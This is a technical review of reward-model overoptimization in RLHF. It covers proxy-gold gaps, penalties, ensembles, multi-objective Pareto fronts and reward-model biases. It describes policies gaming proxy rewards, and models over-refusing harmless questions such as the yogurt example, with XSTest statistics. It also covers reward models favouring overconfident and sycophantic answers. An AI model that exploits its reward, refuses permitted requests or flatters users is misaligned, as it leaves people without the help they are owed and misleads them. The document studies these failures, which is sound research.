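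The correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the remaining gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy explained roughly 57% and 41% of the variation. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate it a little, but proxies with similar accuracy did sometimes lead to very different policies. With one gold model, the gold score barely declined as n increased in best-of-n, while with another it declined for nearly every proxy.

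One reason is that a reward model's accuracy counts every pair equally, while optimization depends mostly on how the model ranks the best responses. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when each pair compared one of the best responses with a middling one. Collecting more responses per prompt also helped slightly.

A second experiment, which used human labels, supports the same point. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds. Accuracy within each group varied by about a percentage point. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, on both summaries and assistant chat.

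### Larger reward models and more data

The simplest safeguard is a better proxy. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a larger proxy reduced b and left a nearly unchanged. In another illustrative example with a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much new data improved it substantially.

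Developers can also collect comparisons of the policy's current responses during training and use them to fit a new reward model. Under the formula, splitting the distance d into k equal rounds adds b · d · log k to the gold score. In the worked example, covering d = 9 in two rounds would give 3.6 instead of 1.1, because each round would stop at its own peak. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. Even if both assumptions hold, new rounds would not reduce the regressional effect, which is part of a.

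### KL and chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty adds little computation and is used nearly universally, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would have wrongly inferred an improvement. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

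Stopping early can still be very valuable. In the language model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, and optimizing with no penalty cut this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, but they improved only slightly on the reference policy, and χ² was only slightly better than KL. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

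### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models give a response 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, the mean is 2 but the lowest score is still 1.

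The experiments used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. For best-of-n, the two cautious methods eliminated overoptimization and improved the final gold score by about 75% over a single proxy, but optimizing the plain mean still led to overoptimization. For PPO, the cautious methods needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization completely, while a single proxy needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

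Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that ensembles from separate pretraining runs beat those that differed only in their fine-tuning. But some exploits still worked against both kinds of ensemble because every member made the same mistake. For example, policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

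The two results are compatible. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared a pretrained model, but they were trained on labels from a gold model with random noise added, and averaging over models should handle random noise well. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, whose quirks all the members can learn. Their result is the better guide to practice, and it suggests that ensembles mainly remove errors specific to one model.

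Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so some ensembles reduce it by sharing most of their parameters across members. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with separate small adapters resisted reward hacking better than members with separate final layers. This fits the idea that variety among members matters more than their number.

### Attribute scores and worst-case rewards

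Another approach gives the reward model more detailed labels. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined ordinary comparisons with ratings for attributes such as correctness and coherence. They optimized policies on prompts from a different distribution than the reward model's training data, a harder test than in most earlier work. Averaging the scores of an ordinary reward model and a separate attribute model made the gold score rise steadily under PPO. Under best-of-n, the average did worse than the ordinary model alone, because the attribute model had less training data and was too weak.

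Training both on a shared network fixed this. The combined model outperformed every alternative tested, and its overall score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores. The benefit seems to come from what the network learns from the ratings, not from optimizing for more scores.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead treats the proxy as flawed. Its method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward function that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's outputs. An exact formula for this worst case gives a tighter guarantee than the earlier bound. For r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² of 5, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.35 to 0.40.

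In their language model test, the proxy had 70 million parameters and the model used as the true reward had 8 billion. The robust method had a better worst-case reward than either an ensemble or the χ² method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and its true reward was competitive. The main difficulty is choosing r. A low value makes the policy very cautious, while a high value can make it rely too heavily on the proxy. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, 0.4 for the language model, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose. Measuring r directly would require the true reward, which the proxy was meant to replace.

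## How does overoptimization change the shape of a front?

Overoptimization makes a policy look better than it is, and with two reward models it can also misrepresent the trade-off between the objectives. This can happen because the two reward models may make the same mistakes or opposite ones, and because training may push some policies on the front much further than others. Both effects are easy to calculate by hand when the scores are normally distributed.

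### A front from normally distributed scores

Suppose each response has two true qualities, u₁ and u₂, and two reward model scores, r₁ and r₂. Under the reference policy, all four have mean zero and are jointly normal, so any weighted sum of them is also normal.

With weights w, the factor by which the best policy multiplies each response's probability becomes e^((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β). With a single score x of variance 1, the reference density is proportional to e^(−x²/2), and completing the square gives

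e^(−x²/2) · e^(x/β) = constant · e^(−(x − 1/β)²/2)

The result is a normal curve with the same spread, but its mean has moved from 0 to 1/β. With several correlated quantities, each mean moves by that quantity's covariance with the weighted score, divided by β:

- mean of rᵢ = (w₁·Cov(rᵢ, r₁) + w₂·Cov(rᵢ, r₂)) / β
- mean of uᵢ = (w₁·Cov(uᵢ, r₁) + w₂·Cov(uᵢ, r₂)) / β
- KL divergence = Var(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / (2β²)

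In matrix notation, these are Σrr w/β, Σur w/β and w′Σrr w/(2β²), where Σrr contains the covariances among the scores and Σur contains the covariances between the true qualities and the scores.

The first line gives the plotted front and the second gives the true one. Both are straight because the means are proportional to the weights. The fronts that Rame and colleagues plotted bulge outward, so the Gaussian model doesn't predict curvature well. It's more useful for showing where the endpoints and midpoint land and how far they are from their true positions.

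### Three patterns of error

Let each score be the true quality plus an error that is independent of both qualities. The true qualities and the errors each have variance 1, and β is 1. The remaining free parameters are the correlation between the true qualities and the correlation between the errors. In the table below, the reference policy is at (0, 0), and the endpoint has all its weight on the first objective. The other endpoint is its mirror image.

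| Errors | Correlation of true qualities | Correlation of errors | Endpoint: plotted | Endpoint: true | Midpoint: plotted | Midpoint: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shared | −0.5 | 0.8 | (2, 0.3) | (1, −0.5) | (1.15, 1.15) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Opposed | 0 | −0.8 | (2, −0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) |

When the errors are independent, the regressional Goodhart effect acts on both axes and makes every plotted coordinate twice its true value. The front keeps its shape, so anyone using it to choose a trade-off would still choose correctly.

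The plotted front has the right shape only because the two reward models are equally noisy. If the second model's error had a variance of 3, the midpoint would appear at (1, 2), although its true position would still be (0.5, 0.5). A reader would conclude that equal weights favour the second objective, when both objectives had improved by the same amount.

Errors shared by the reward models hide a real conflict between the objectives. For example, both models might give extra points to long answers. Training on the first reward then makes answers longer, which raises the second score too. The resulting endpoint appears to beat the reference policy on both objectives, but its true quality on the second has fallen by 0.5. The exaggeration is worst for the balanced policies in the middle of the front, which many users would choose. Their plotted gain is 4.6 times the true gain, compared with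 twice the true gain for the endpoint on the objective it was trained on.

Shared errors can also make a trade-off look like an improvement on both objectives. Halving β to 0.5 doubles every coordinate, so the endpoint moves from (2, 0.3) to (4, 0.6) on the plot, and the new policy seems to dominate the old one. The endpoint's true position has moved from (1, −0.5) to (2, −1), which is better on the first objective and worse on the second.

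Opposed errors have the reverse effect and make the goals appear to conflict when they don't. Suppose the harmlessness model overrates refusals and the helpfulness model underrates them. Training on harmlessness then produces more refusals and appears to lower helpfulness by 0.8 points, but true helpfulness doesn't fall. The ends of the front are inflated most, with an endpoint's score on its own axis at twice the true gain, compared with 1.2 times at the midpoint. A user would think the two goals compete strongly and might give up some of one unnecessarily.

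The plotted scores can't show which case applies. In the shared case, the two scores have a correlation of 0.15 under the reference policy, while the true qualities have a correlation of −0.5. In the opposed case, the scores have a correlation of −0.4 and the qualities are uncorrelated. Telling the cases apart requires some measurement of the true qualities, or at least scorers with different errors.

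The Gaussian model alone produces inflation but no downturn. The average of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, the true quality weighted as the user wants, equals its variance under the reference policy divided by β, so it can't be negative and keeps growing as β shrinks. As with a single reward, a fall in true quality must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute such falls mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, an effect the Gaussian model leaves out.

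### The ends move further than the middle

Policies on the same front can be at very different distances from the reference policy, even when they share a KL coefficient β. If two scores each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is c, the KL divergence at an endpoint is 1/(2β²), because the weighted score there is one of the two scores. At the midpoint, the weighted score is their average, which has a variance of (1 + c)/2, so the KL divergence is (1 + c)/2 times that at an endpoint.

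If the scores are uncorrelated, the midpoint has half. If they are strongly opposed, it has very little, because whatever raises one score lowers the other, leaving little to gain by moving.

Lee and colleagues measured how opposed real reward models are, using test responses from a model that had not yet been optimized for either reward. The rank correlation between the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards was about −0.65 on both the Anthropic data and BeaverTails. The two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order 26% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

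With −0.65 as a rough stand-in for c, the midpoint has 0.175 of an endpoint's KL divergence, so the endpoints move about 5.7 times as far. A rank correlation isn't quite the same as an ordinary one. For jointly normal scores, −0.65 corresponds to about −0.67, which would make the factor 6. The same calculation gives other pairs of objectives smaller factors:

| Objectives and data | Rank correlation | Endpoint KL divergence ÷ midpoint KL divergence |
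|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful, Anthropic | −0.65 | 5.7 |
| Harmless and helpful, BeaverTails | −0.66 | 5.8 |
| Humorous and helpful, BeaverTails | −0.43 | 3.5 |
| Humorous and helpful, Anthropic | −0.35 | 3.1 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness, Reddit | −0.19 | 2.5 |

These correlations are between scores, so they don't measure how much the goals themselves conflict. If error made up half of each score's variance, as in the three cases above, −0.65 would be the average of the true correlation and the error correlation. The true correlation could then be anywhere from −1 to −0.3. The goals would still have to conflict to some extent, but more than half of the measured correlation could come from negatively correlated errors.

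The factor of 5.7 also assumes that the scores have equal variances, that training reaches the best policy, and that the KL coefficient stays fixed. The last assumption often fails, because many PPO implementations use a controller that raises the coefficient when the KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when it is below. Lee and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.2 but also a target of 3. When each weight vector has its own training run, such a controller pulls all the policies toward the same KL divergence. A single adjustable model trained with one coefficient for all weight vectors lacks this correction, so the ends of its front could still move much further than the middle.

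KL divergence affects the shape of the front even if the reward models are perfect. If every policy had the same KL divergence instead of the same KL coefficient, then with c at −0.65, both of the midpoint's scores would rise by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of 5.7) relative to the endpoints, and the straight front would become an arc of an ellipse. So a front that bulges in the middle may come from a better method or from one that optimizes the middle policies harder.

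Using the same coefficient also doesn't make different methods comparable. Lee and colleagues point out that some of a single adjustable model's behaviour doesn't change with the weights. Across a balanced mix of two-objective weight vectors, each reward has an average weight of one half in training this shared behaviour, as if the KL coefficient were twice that of an expert trained on one reward. The front improved when they reduced the coefficient to compensate, but they had also raised the KL target, so part of the gain may have come from allowing the policy to move further.

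### How a true front can bend back

In the gold-model experiments, quality peaked at some distance from the reference policy and then fell. If the peak comes at a similar KL divergence for every weight vector, the endpoints will pass it first, and their true quality may then be falling while the middle of the front is still improving.

A small extension of the Gaussian model shows what this does to a front. Let the scores have variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.65, and let β be 0.5. Assume the scores are exactly right for policies with a KL divergence of up to 1. Past that, each additional unit of KL divergence lowers both true qualities by a point that the reward models fail to notice. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

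| Weights | KL divergence | Plotted scores | True qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.35) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.61 | (1.01, −0.31) | (1.01, −0.31) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.94 | (1.34, −0.64) | (1.34, −0.64) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.41 | (1.67, −0.97) | (1.26, −1.38) |
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | (2.00, −1.30) | (1.00, −2.30) |

On the plot, the first score rises steadily as its weight increases, and no point dominates another. In true quality, however, the policy with weights (0.8, 0.2) is better on both objectives than the two policies with more weight on the first. The same thing happens at the other end, so four of the usual eleven policies are dominated. Filtering out dominated points before plotting wouldn't remove these four, because they aren't dominated on the plotted scores. They also add to the hypervolume, although they would add nothing if the axes showed true quality.

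A user who cares only about the first objective would naturally set its weight to 1 and get a true quality of 1.00, but a weight of 0.8 would have given 1.34.

Lee and colleagues found a bend of this kind when they rescored their fronts with held-out reward models. On the Anthropic data, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both axes. This supports the idea that true fronts can bend back, but unequal distance is probably not the main cause of this bend. The score correlations on BeaverTails were almost identical, so the ends of those fronts should have moved about as far relative to the middle, but Lee and colleagues report that the problem did not arise there. They attribute the bend to a specific mistake in the harmlessness reward model that affects the Anthropic prompts.

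Bounding the rewards is one way to limit overoptimization at the ends of a front. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method called PAR, which replaces a response's score with the Bradley–Terry probability that it beats a reference response, a number between 0 and 1. If both rewards have this form, any weighted average of them is also between 0 and 1, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can't make any response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before training. Ordinary scores have no fixed bounds, so a response with an extreme score on one reward can become far more likely at that reward's end of the front.

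### Proxy points for two rewards at once

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization in policies with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They looked for each reward's proxy point, the value beyond which raising the reward lowers measured quality, and asked whether this value depends on the other reward.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a dataset of transcribed conversations between people. Given a short stretch of conversation, the policy had to write the next utterance. One reward was METEOR, which compares the policy's reply with the person's actual reply by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The other was an intent score. A classifier sorted both replies into categories such as informing, asking a question or giving a direction, and the policy earned 1 if the categories matched and 0 otherwise.

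Human ratings would have been expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues built an evaluation score from six automatic metrics. Three measured word overlap with the real reply (SacreBLEU, BLEU and ROUGE-2), and the other three measured the variety and length of the policy's text. They rescaled each metric from 0 to 1, averaged the metrics within each group, and then averaged the two group scores.

The experiment uses metrics chosen so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, and according to the paper, the score was not meant to model human preferences. The experiment is therefore useful for studying what happens when quality peaks and then falls, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens with real reward models.

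To find the proxy points, they first trained policies on one reward at a time, using PPO with no KL penalty and five random seeds. With each reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then plotted the evaluation score against both rewards together and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the data. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the proxy points they had found for each reward separately.

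Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between the rewards shifts the proxy points. The Gaussian model makes this plausible. Training on METEOR also changes a correlated intent score, so the METEOR value at which quality peaks reflects changes in both. Their data show that proxy points interact, but are weaker evidence that correlation is the cause, because they used only one pair of rewards and never varied the correlation. The peak could also shift with uncorrelated rewards if the best value of one depended on the value of the other.

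The fitted peak is also somewhat uncertain because all the data came from policies maximizing a single reward, and no policy had reached the peak. A polynomial of degree 10 can bend a great deal where data are sparse, so Moskovitz and colleagues ignored the parts of the surface with few data points.

Because the rewards interact, a fixed cutoff on each axis of a Pareto front can't separate useful from harmful optimization. A METEOR score of 0.23 might be safe alongside one intent score and too high alongside another, so the boundary is a curve across the plot.

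### Training toward the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained policies to reach the proxy points without going past them. Ordinary PPO gives each reward a fixed weight, but their methods treat the proxy points as constraints and adjust the weights, known as Lagrange multipliers, during training. For example, the weight on the METEOR score rises when the score is below its proxy point and falls when it is above.

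They compared four versions with ordinary PPO:

- μ-PPO keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each reward to be at least at its proxy point. The weights can't go below zero, so a reward may drift past the target.
- ξ-PPO requires each reward to be exactly at its proxy point. Its weights can go negative, which pushes down a score that has gone too high.
- All-PPO maximizes the weighted rewards but requires each one to stay at or below its proxy point.
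- PPO-SAT uses fixed weights and penalizes the squared distance between each reward and its proxy point.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead by the end. The intent score under μ-PPO continued past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did worse than both, probably because its weights swung up and down during training. The comparison was reasonably fair, since PPO and PPO-SAT each got ten runs for tuning their weights, as many as it took to find the proxy points.

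Two further tests suggest that where the target is set matters. Setting targets 10% lower sped up early progress but reduced the final score, and setting them 10% higher led to overoptimization. Proxy points from the joint surface also worked better than those from each reward separately, which is the best evidence that the interaction is not an artifact of the fitted polynomial.

The constrained approach was also less sensitive to training length. Moskovitz and colleagues had tuned everything for 128,000-step runs, and when they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO's performance was more stable. The right fixed weights can depend on training length because the rewards may pass their proxy points at different times.

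Finding the proxy points takes several training runs, so they also tried searching for them during one longer run. This version trains the policy toward a pair of targets, checks the evaluation score, and uses Nelder–Mead, a standard search method, to choose the next pair. It worked well and saved a lot of computation, but the range of achievable targets was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

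These experiments were small, with one dataset, two rewards and a small language model. Each run used a single GPU, and most took 8 to 10 hours. Every method also needs occasional access to the true measure of quality, which developers usually lack. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training occasionally to collect human ratings.

ξ-PPO would look bad on an ordinary Pareto front, whose axes show the training rewards. It is designed to stop at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, so any policy that went past both values would dominate it, even though that policy's replies were worse by the evaluation score. Comparing methods on training rewards therefore penalizes those that avoid overoptimization.

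### What happens to exploits when experts are merged?

In Rewarded Soups, each expert can learn to exploit its own reward model, and it isn't obvious whether averaging the experts' parameters removes those exploits.

Rame and colleagues show that when the experts' parameters stay close together, averaging them approximates averaging their predictions. Suppose the helpfulness expert opens 80% of its answers with a compliment and the harmlessness expert never does. An equal average would open about 40% of its answers that way. If both experts did so 80% of the time, the rate would stay at 80%. Merging should therefore dilute an exploit unless both experts share it. An exploit that depends on several unusual choices in a row may disappear, since diluting each choice makes the whole sequence much rarer.

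In the Gaussian model, multi-objective decoding applied to whole responses produces exactly the policy that MORLHF would find by training on the weighted sum of rewards. Decoding takes a weighted product of the experts' probabilities, which combines their factors e^(r₁/β) and e^(r₂/β) into e^((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β). Because both methods optimize the same weighted errors, combining experts this way offers no protection against overoptimization that direct training lacks.

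How much of the midpoint's gain is real then depends on two correlations. With c_u for the true qualities, c_e for the errors, and equal variances throughout, the true share of the plotted gain is

(1 + c_u) / ((1 + c_u) + (1 + c_e))

At the endpoints, the share on the objective being optimized is always 50%. At the midpoint, it is 50% with independent errors, 22% in the shared case and 83% in the opposed case. So combining two rewards cancels error only if the errors are less correlated than the qualities. An ensemble of reward models for a single objective easily meets this condition because all its members measure the same quality, which makes c_u equal to 1. Two members with independent errors would raise the share to 67%. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so their errors would have to conflict even more to meet it.

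The image captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues is a partial test with other scorers. They merged an expert trained on BLEU1 with one trained on ROUGE and scored the results with metrics that neither had trained on. The merged models consistently did better than the experts on metrics that aren't weighted sums of the training rewards. This fits the idea that each expert overspecialized in its own metric and that merging undoes some of the damage. However, all these metrics compare captions with the same human-written ones, so a caption that exploits one may well exploit the others.

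Merging can even improve an expert's score on its own reward. In the image generation experiment, mixing 10% or 20% of the expert trained on the smaller dataset's reward model into the other expert raised both scores, so the merged models dominated the unmerged expert on the plotted rewards. Overoptimization can't explain this, since it would leave the expert's own score high. More likely, fine-tuning had not found the best available policy for that reward, and averaging reduced some of the noise.

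### When does a front reduce misspecification?

Rame and colleagues make the stronger argument that Rewarded Soups reduces reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward used in training and what the user actually wants. Under their lemma, some merged model is optimal for a user if the merged models cover the Pareto front of the training rewards and the user's reward is a weighted sum of those rewards, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

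A policy that is optimal for a weighted sum lies on the Pareto front, or ties with one that does. The merged models are assumed to cover the front, which proves that one of them is optimal for that sum. In the captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues came close to the best result both by setting the merging weights equal to the user's weights and by choosing the merging weights on separate validation data.

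The lemma covers misspecification where the developer has the right rewards but doesn't know how much each user cares about them, not errors in the rewards themselves. If r₁ is true helpfulness plus an error, the reward of a user who wants true helpfulness isn't a weighted sum of r₁ and r₂, so the second condition fails.

The three cases show how much this can matter to a user who cares only about the first quality. The policies compared all have a KL divergence of 1, so none has an advantage from moving further. The best policy for this user follows the best linear prediction of u₁ from the two scores.

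With independent errors, the prediction is 0.5r₁, so the second score is irrelevant and the endpoint is the right choice. Following the lemma therefore gives the right answer here, even though its condition fails.

With shared errors, the prediction is about 0.55r₁ − 0.33r₂. The second score gets a negative weight because the true qualities conflict and because subtracting it removes some of the error it shares with the first. The policy with these weights has a true first quality of 1.20, versus 1.00 at the endpoint. No point on an ordinary front has a negative weight, so none of the merged models is best for this user, however finely the weights are spaced.

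With opposed errors, the prediction is about 0.60r₁ + 0.24r₂, which gives weights of (0.71, 0.29). A user who cares only about the first objective does better with more than a quarter of the weight on the second, because the opposed errors partly cancel. At equal KL divergence, these weights give true qualities of (1.09, 0.44), compared with (1, 0) at the endpoint, so the endpoint is dominated even without a downturn.

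Rame and colleagues suggest choosing the merging weights on validation data. This would find the best available policy for any user's reward, including one that isn't a weighted sum, provided the developer scores the validation data with that reward. If the developer uses the training reward models instead, their errors will also affect the choice of weights.

Some users' preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum. A user might want the most helpful answer that meets a minimum standard of safety, and extra helpfulness wouldn't make up for falling below it. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards can't represent all human preferences, and propose training on more varied rewards so that weighted sums come closer to what people want. This seems likely to help users with unusual priorities, but it can remedy errors in the reward models only if the new models make different mistakes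 from the old ones.

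## What do the common reward models pay for by mistake?

The best-documented mistake is that the GPT-2-large harmlessness model, which scored the fronts of Rewards-in-Context, HaM and MAESTRO, rewards refusals of harmless questions. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on the Anthropic prompts with most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions like "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The GPT-2-large model gave these refusals positive scores, while a held-out harmlessness model gave them negative ones.

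### Harmlessness: refusing harmless questions

This mistake can explain why the Anthropic fronts bend back only at the harmlessness end. Suppose 30% of the test prompts are harmful, and the training reward model gives every refusal 1 and every answer 0. The held-out model gives 1 for refusing a harmful prompt, −1 for refusing a harmless one, and 0 for answering a harmless one. A policy that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 0.3 under both models. With more weight on harmlessness, the policy might refuse everything. Its training score would then rise to 1, but its held-out score would fall to −0.4 and it would be less helpful. The original plot would show this change as an ordinary trade-off, while the rescored plot would show a loss on both axes.

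Lee and colleagues saw no such effect on BeaverTails because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct, so they treat it as the clean comparison. If every prompt in the example were harmful, both scorers would give a score of 1 to the policy that refuses everything. BeaverTails is cleaner, but it also includes the hunting question, where a refusal is debatable.

The mistake may come from the training data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the responses that Anthropic's crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% refused on safety grounds or explained the harm, as one would hope. In 44.5%, the assistant failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. One person labelled each response,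 so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a reward model could easily learn from such data that not answering is better than answering. The data would contain few examples where answering is better, because most of the prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older language models with DPO, either on the helpfulness comparisons alone or on the full dataset. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to catch needless refusals.

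| Base model | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe prompts refused: full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The refusal count comes from a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it includes some confused responses that aren't principled refusals. Helpfulness comparisons make up about 73% of the full dataset and should discourage refusals. The GPT-2-large harmlessness model learned only from the harmlessness comparisons, so its bias toward refusing is probably stronger than that of a model trained on the full dataset.

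Some of the refusals depend on who the prompt mentions. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those about older people. Removing every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms cut GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts from 33.7% to 23.2%, but Pythia's rose slightly. A harmlessness score averaged over all prompts doesn't show these differences.

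### How noisy are the Anthropic labels?

Many of the labels also look wrong. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. In the training set, its choice matched the original label at least three times out of four for 51,714 pairs and contradicted it at least three times for 20,938, or about 29% of the pairs it answered consistently. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, so this isn't the labels' error rate, but it fits with how often Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers.

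Random labeling errors would do limited damage. If 29% of the labels were flipped at random, a response with a two-point lead would appear to win 66% of the time instead of 88%, and the reward model would learn a lead of about 0.7 points. With enough data, the ranking of responses would stay the same. But the gaps between scores would shrink, so an objective with noisier labels would have less influence at equal weights unless the developer rescaled the rewards.

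The preference for non-answers is more serious because it biases many pairs in the same direction, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove it.

Liu and colleagues then tested ten reward models on the pairs they kept after cleaning the data. Accuracy on harmlessness ranged from 45% to 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Beaver-7B was correct on 62% of the harmlessness pairs but only 25% of one set of helpfulness pairs, where it usually scored the less helpful answer higher. Because GPT-4 supplied the cleaned labels, the test may favour reward models that resemble it.

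### Helpfulness: length, confidence and agreement

Reward models can favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that the preferred responses in preference datasets tend to be longer. A reward model can therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

Results for more recent reward models are mixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each question had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. Padding shouldn't change how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the incorrect one, but it did for all five.

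The oldest of the five, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually chose the padded ones. But several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

On RewardBench 2, a broad test set for reward models, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalized padding in maths. These figures pool different prompts, and some questions need longer answers. A policy can exploit length only by changing its answer to a given prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation across the five models was 0.10. This is a small bias, though long training could amplify it.

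Removing length bias can have side effects. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two earlier fixes made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other gave length its own output in the reward model. Fein and colleagues instead subtracted the direction in a reward model's internal activations that distinguishes padded answers from concise ones. This cut the DeBERTa model's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07, and average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

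Longer answers also tend to have other features that can raise a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. A written scoring checklist doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case where 90.2% of the checklist's weight went to things an answer should include, and longer answers met more of those criteria.

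Two other errors in the study by Fein and colleagues affect helpfulness scores directly:

- **Confidence.** All five models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to a wrong answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.
- **Agreement.** When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. These were questions on which the same models chose the right answer if the user made no suggestion.

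A held-out reward model might not reveal either error, because it would probably make the same mistake.

None of these tests included the GPT-2-large helpfulness reward model used to score Rewards-in-Context, HaM and MAESTRO, so the size of its length bias is unclear. MAESTRO caps responses at 128 tokens, which limits how much a policy could gain from padding them.

### Humour: short, casual replies

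The humour axis in these papers comes from Hugging Face's *humor-no-humor*, a small classifier trained to distinguish jokes from other text. Its model card reports an F1 score of 0.95 but describes the training data only as a joke/no-joke dataset. Detecting jokes is also a different task from judging whether an assistant's reply is funny.

Lee and colleagues say that the humour objective rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations. Their prompts' description of humour starts with "keep it brief and casual" and suggests quick clarifying questions or playful asides. A policy could follow these instructions and score well without being funny.

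They also use the classifier's raw output (logit) for the humorous class as the reward, which has no upper limit. If the other class's logit stays at 0, raising the humorous logit from 5 to 10 increases the classifier's estimated probability of humour only from 99.3% to almost 100%, but it increases the reward by five points. Training therefore strongly pushes the policy to keep exaggerating whatever the classifier responds to.

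He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, trained GPT-2 XL on this humour classifier together with an explicit reward for length. With a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards, responses became longer but the humour score barely rose. Their method, PAMA, which recalculates the weights during training, raised both scores. Long responses can therefore still score well on humour, and the weighted sum may have failed to raise the humour score only because the length reward dominated it.

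### Summary quality and faithfulness

There is much less evidence about the summary scorers. Lee and colleagues used the GPT-2 summary model, trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and the BART faithfulness detector, which lowers the score for content the post doesn't support. They didn't test whether copying or brevity raises either score.

Copying sentences from the post should score well on faithfulness, since a copied sentence can't add anything to the post. A very short summary also has fewer chances to include an unsupported claim. A faithful label from the detector would be correct for both, so the summary model would have to penalize them for being poor summaries. It is an open question whether it does.

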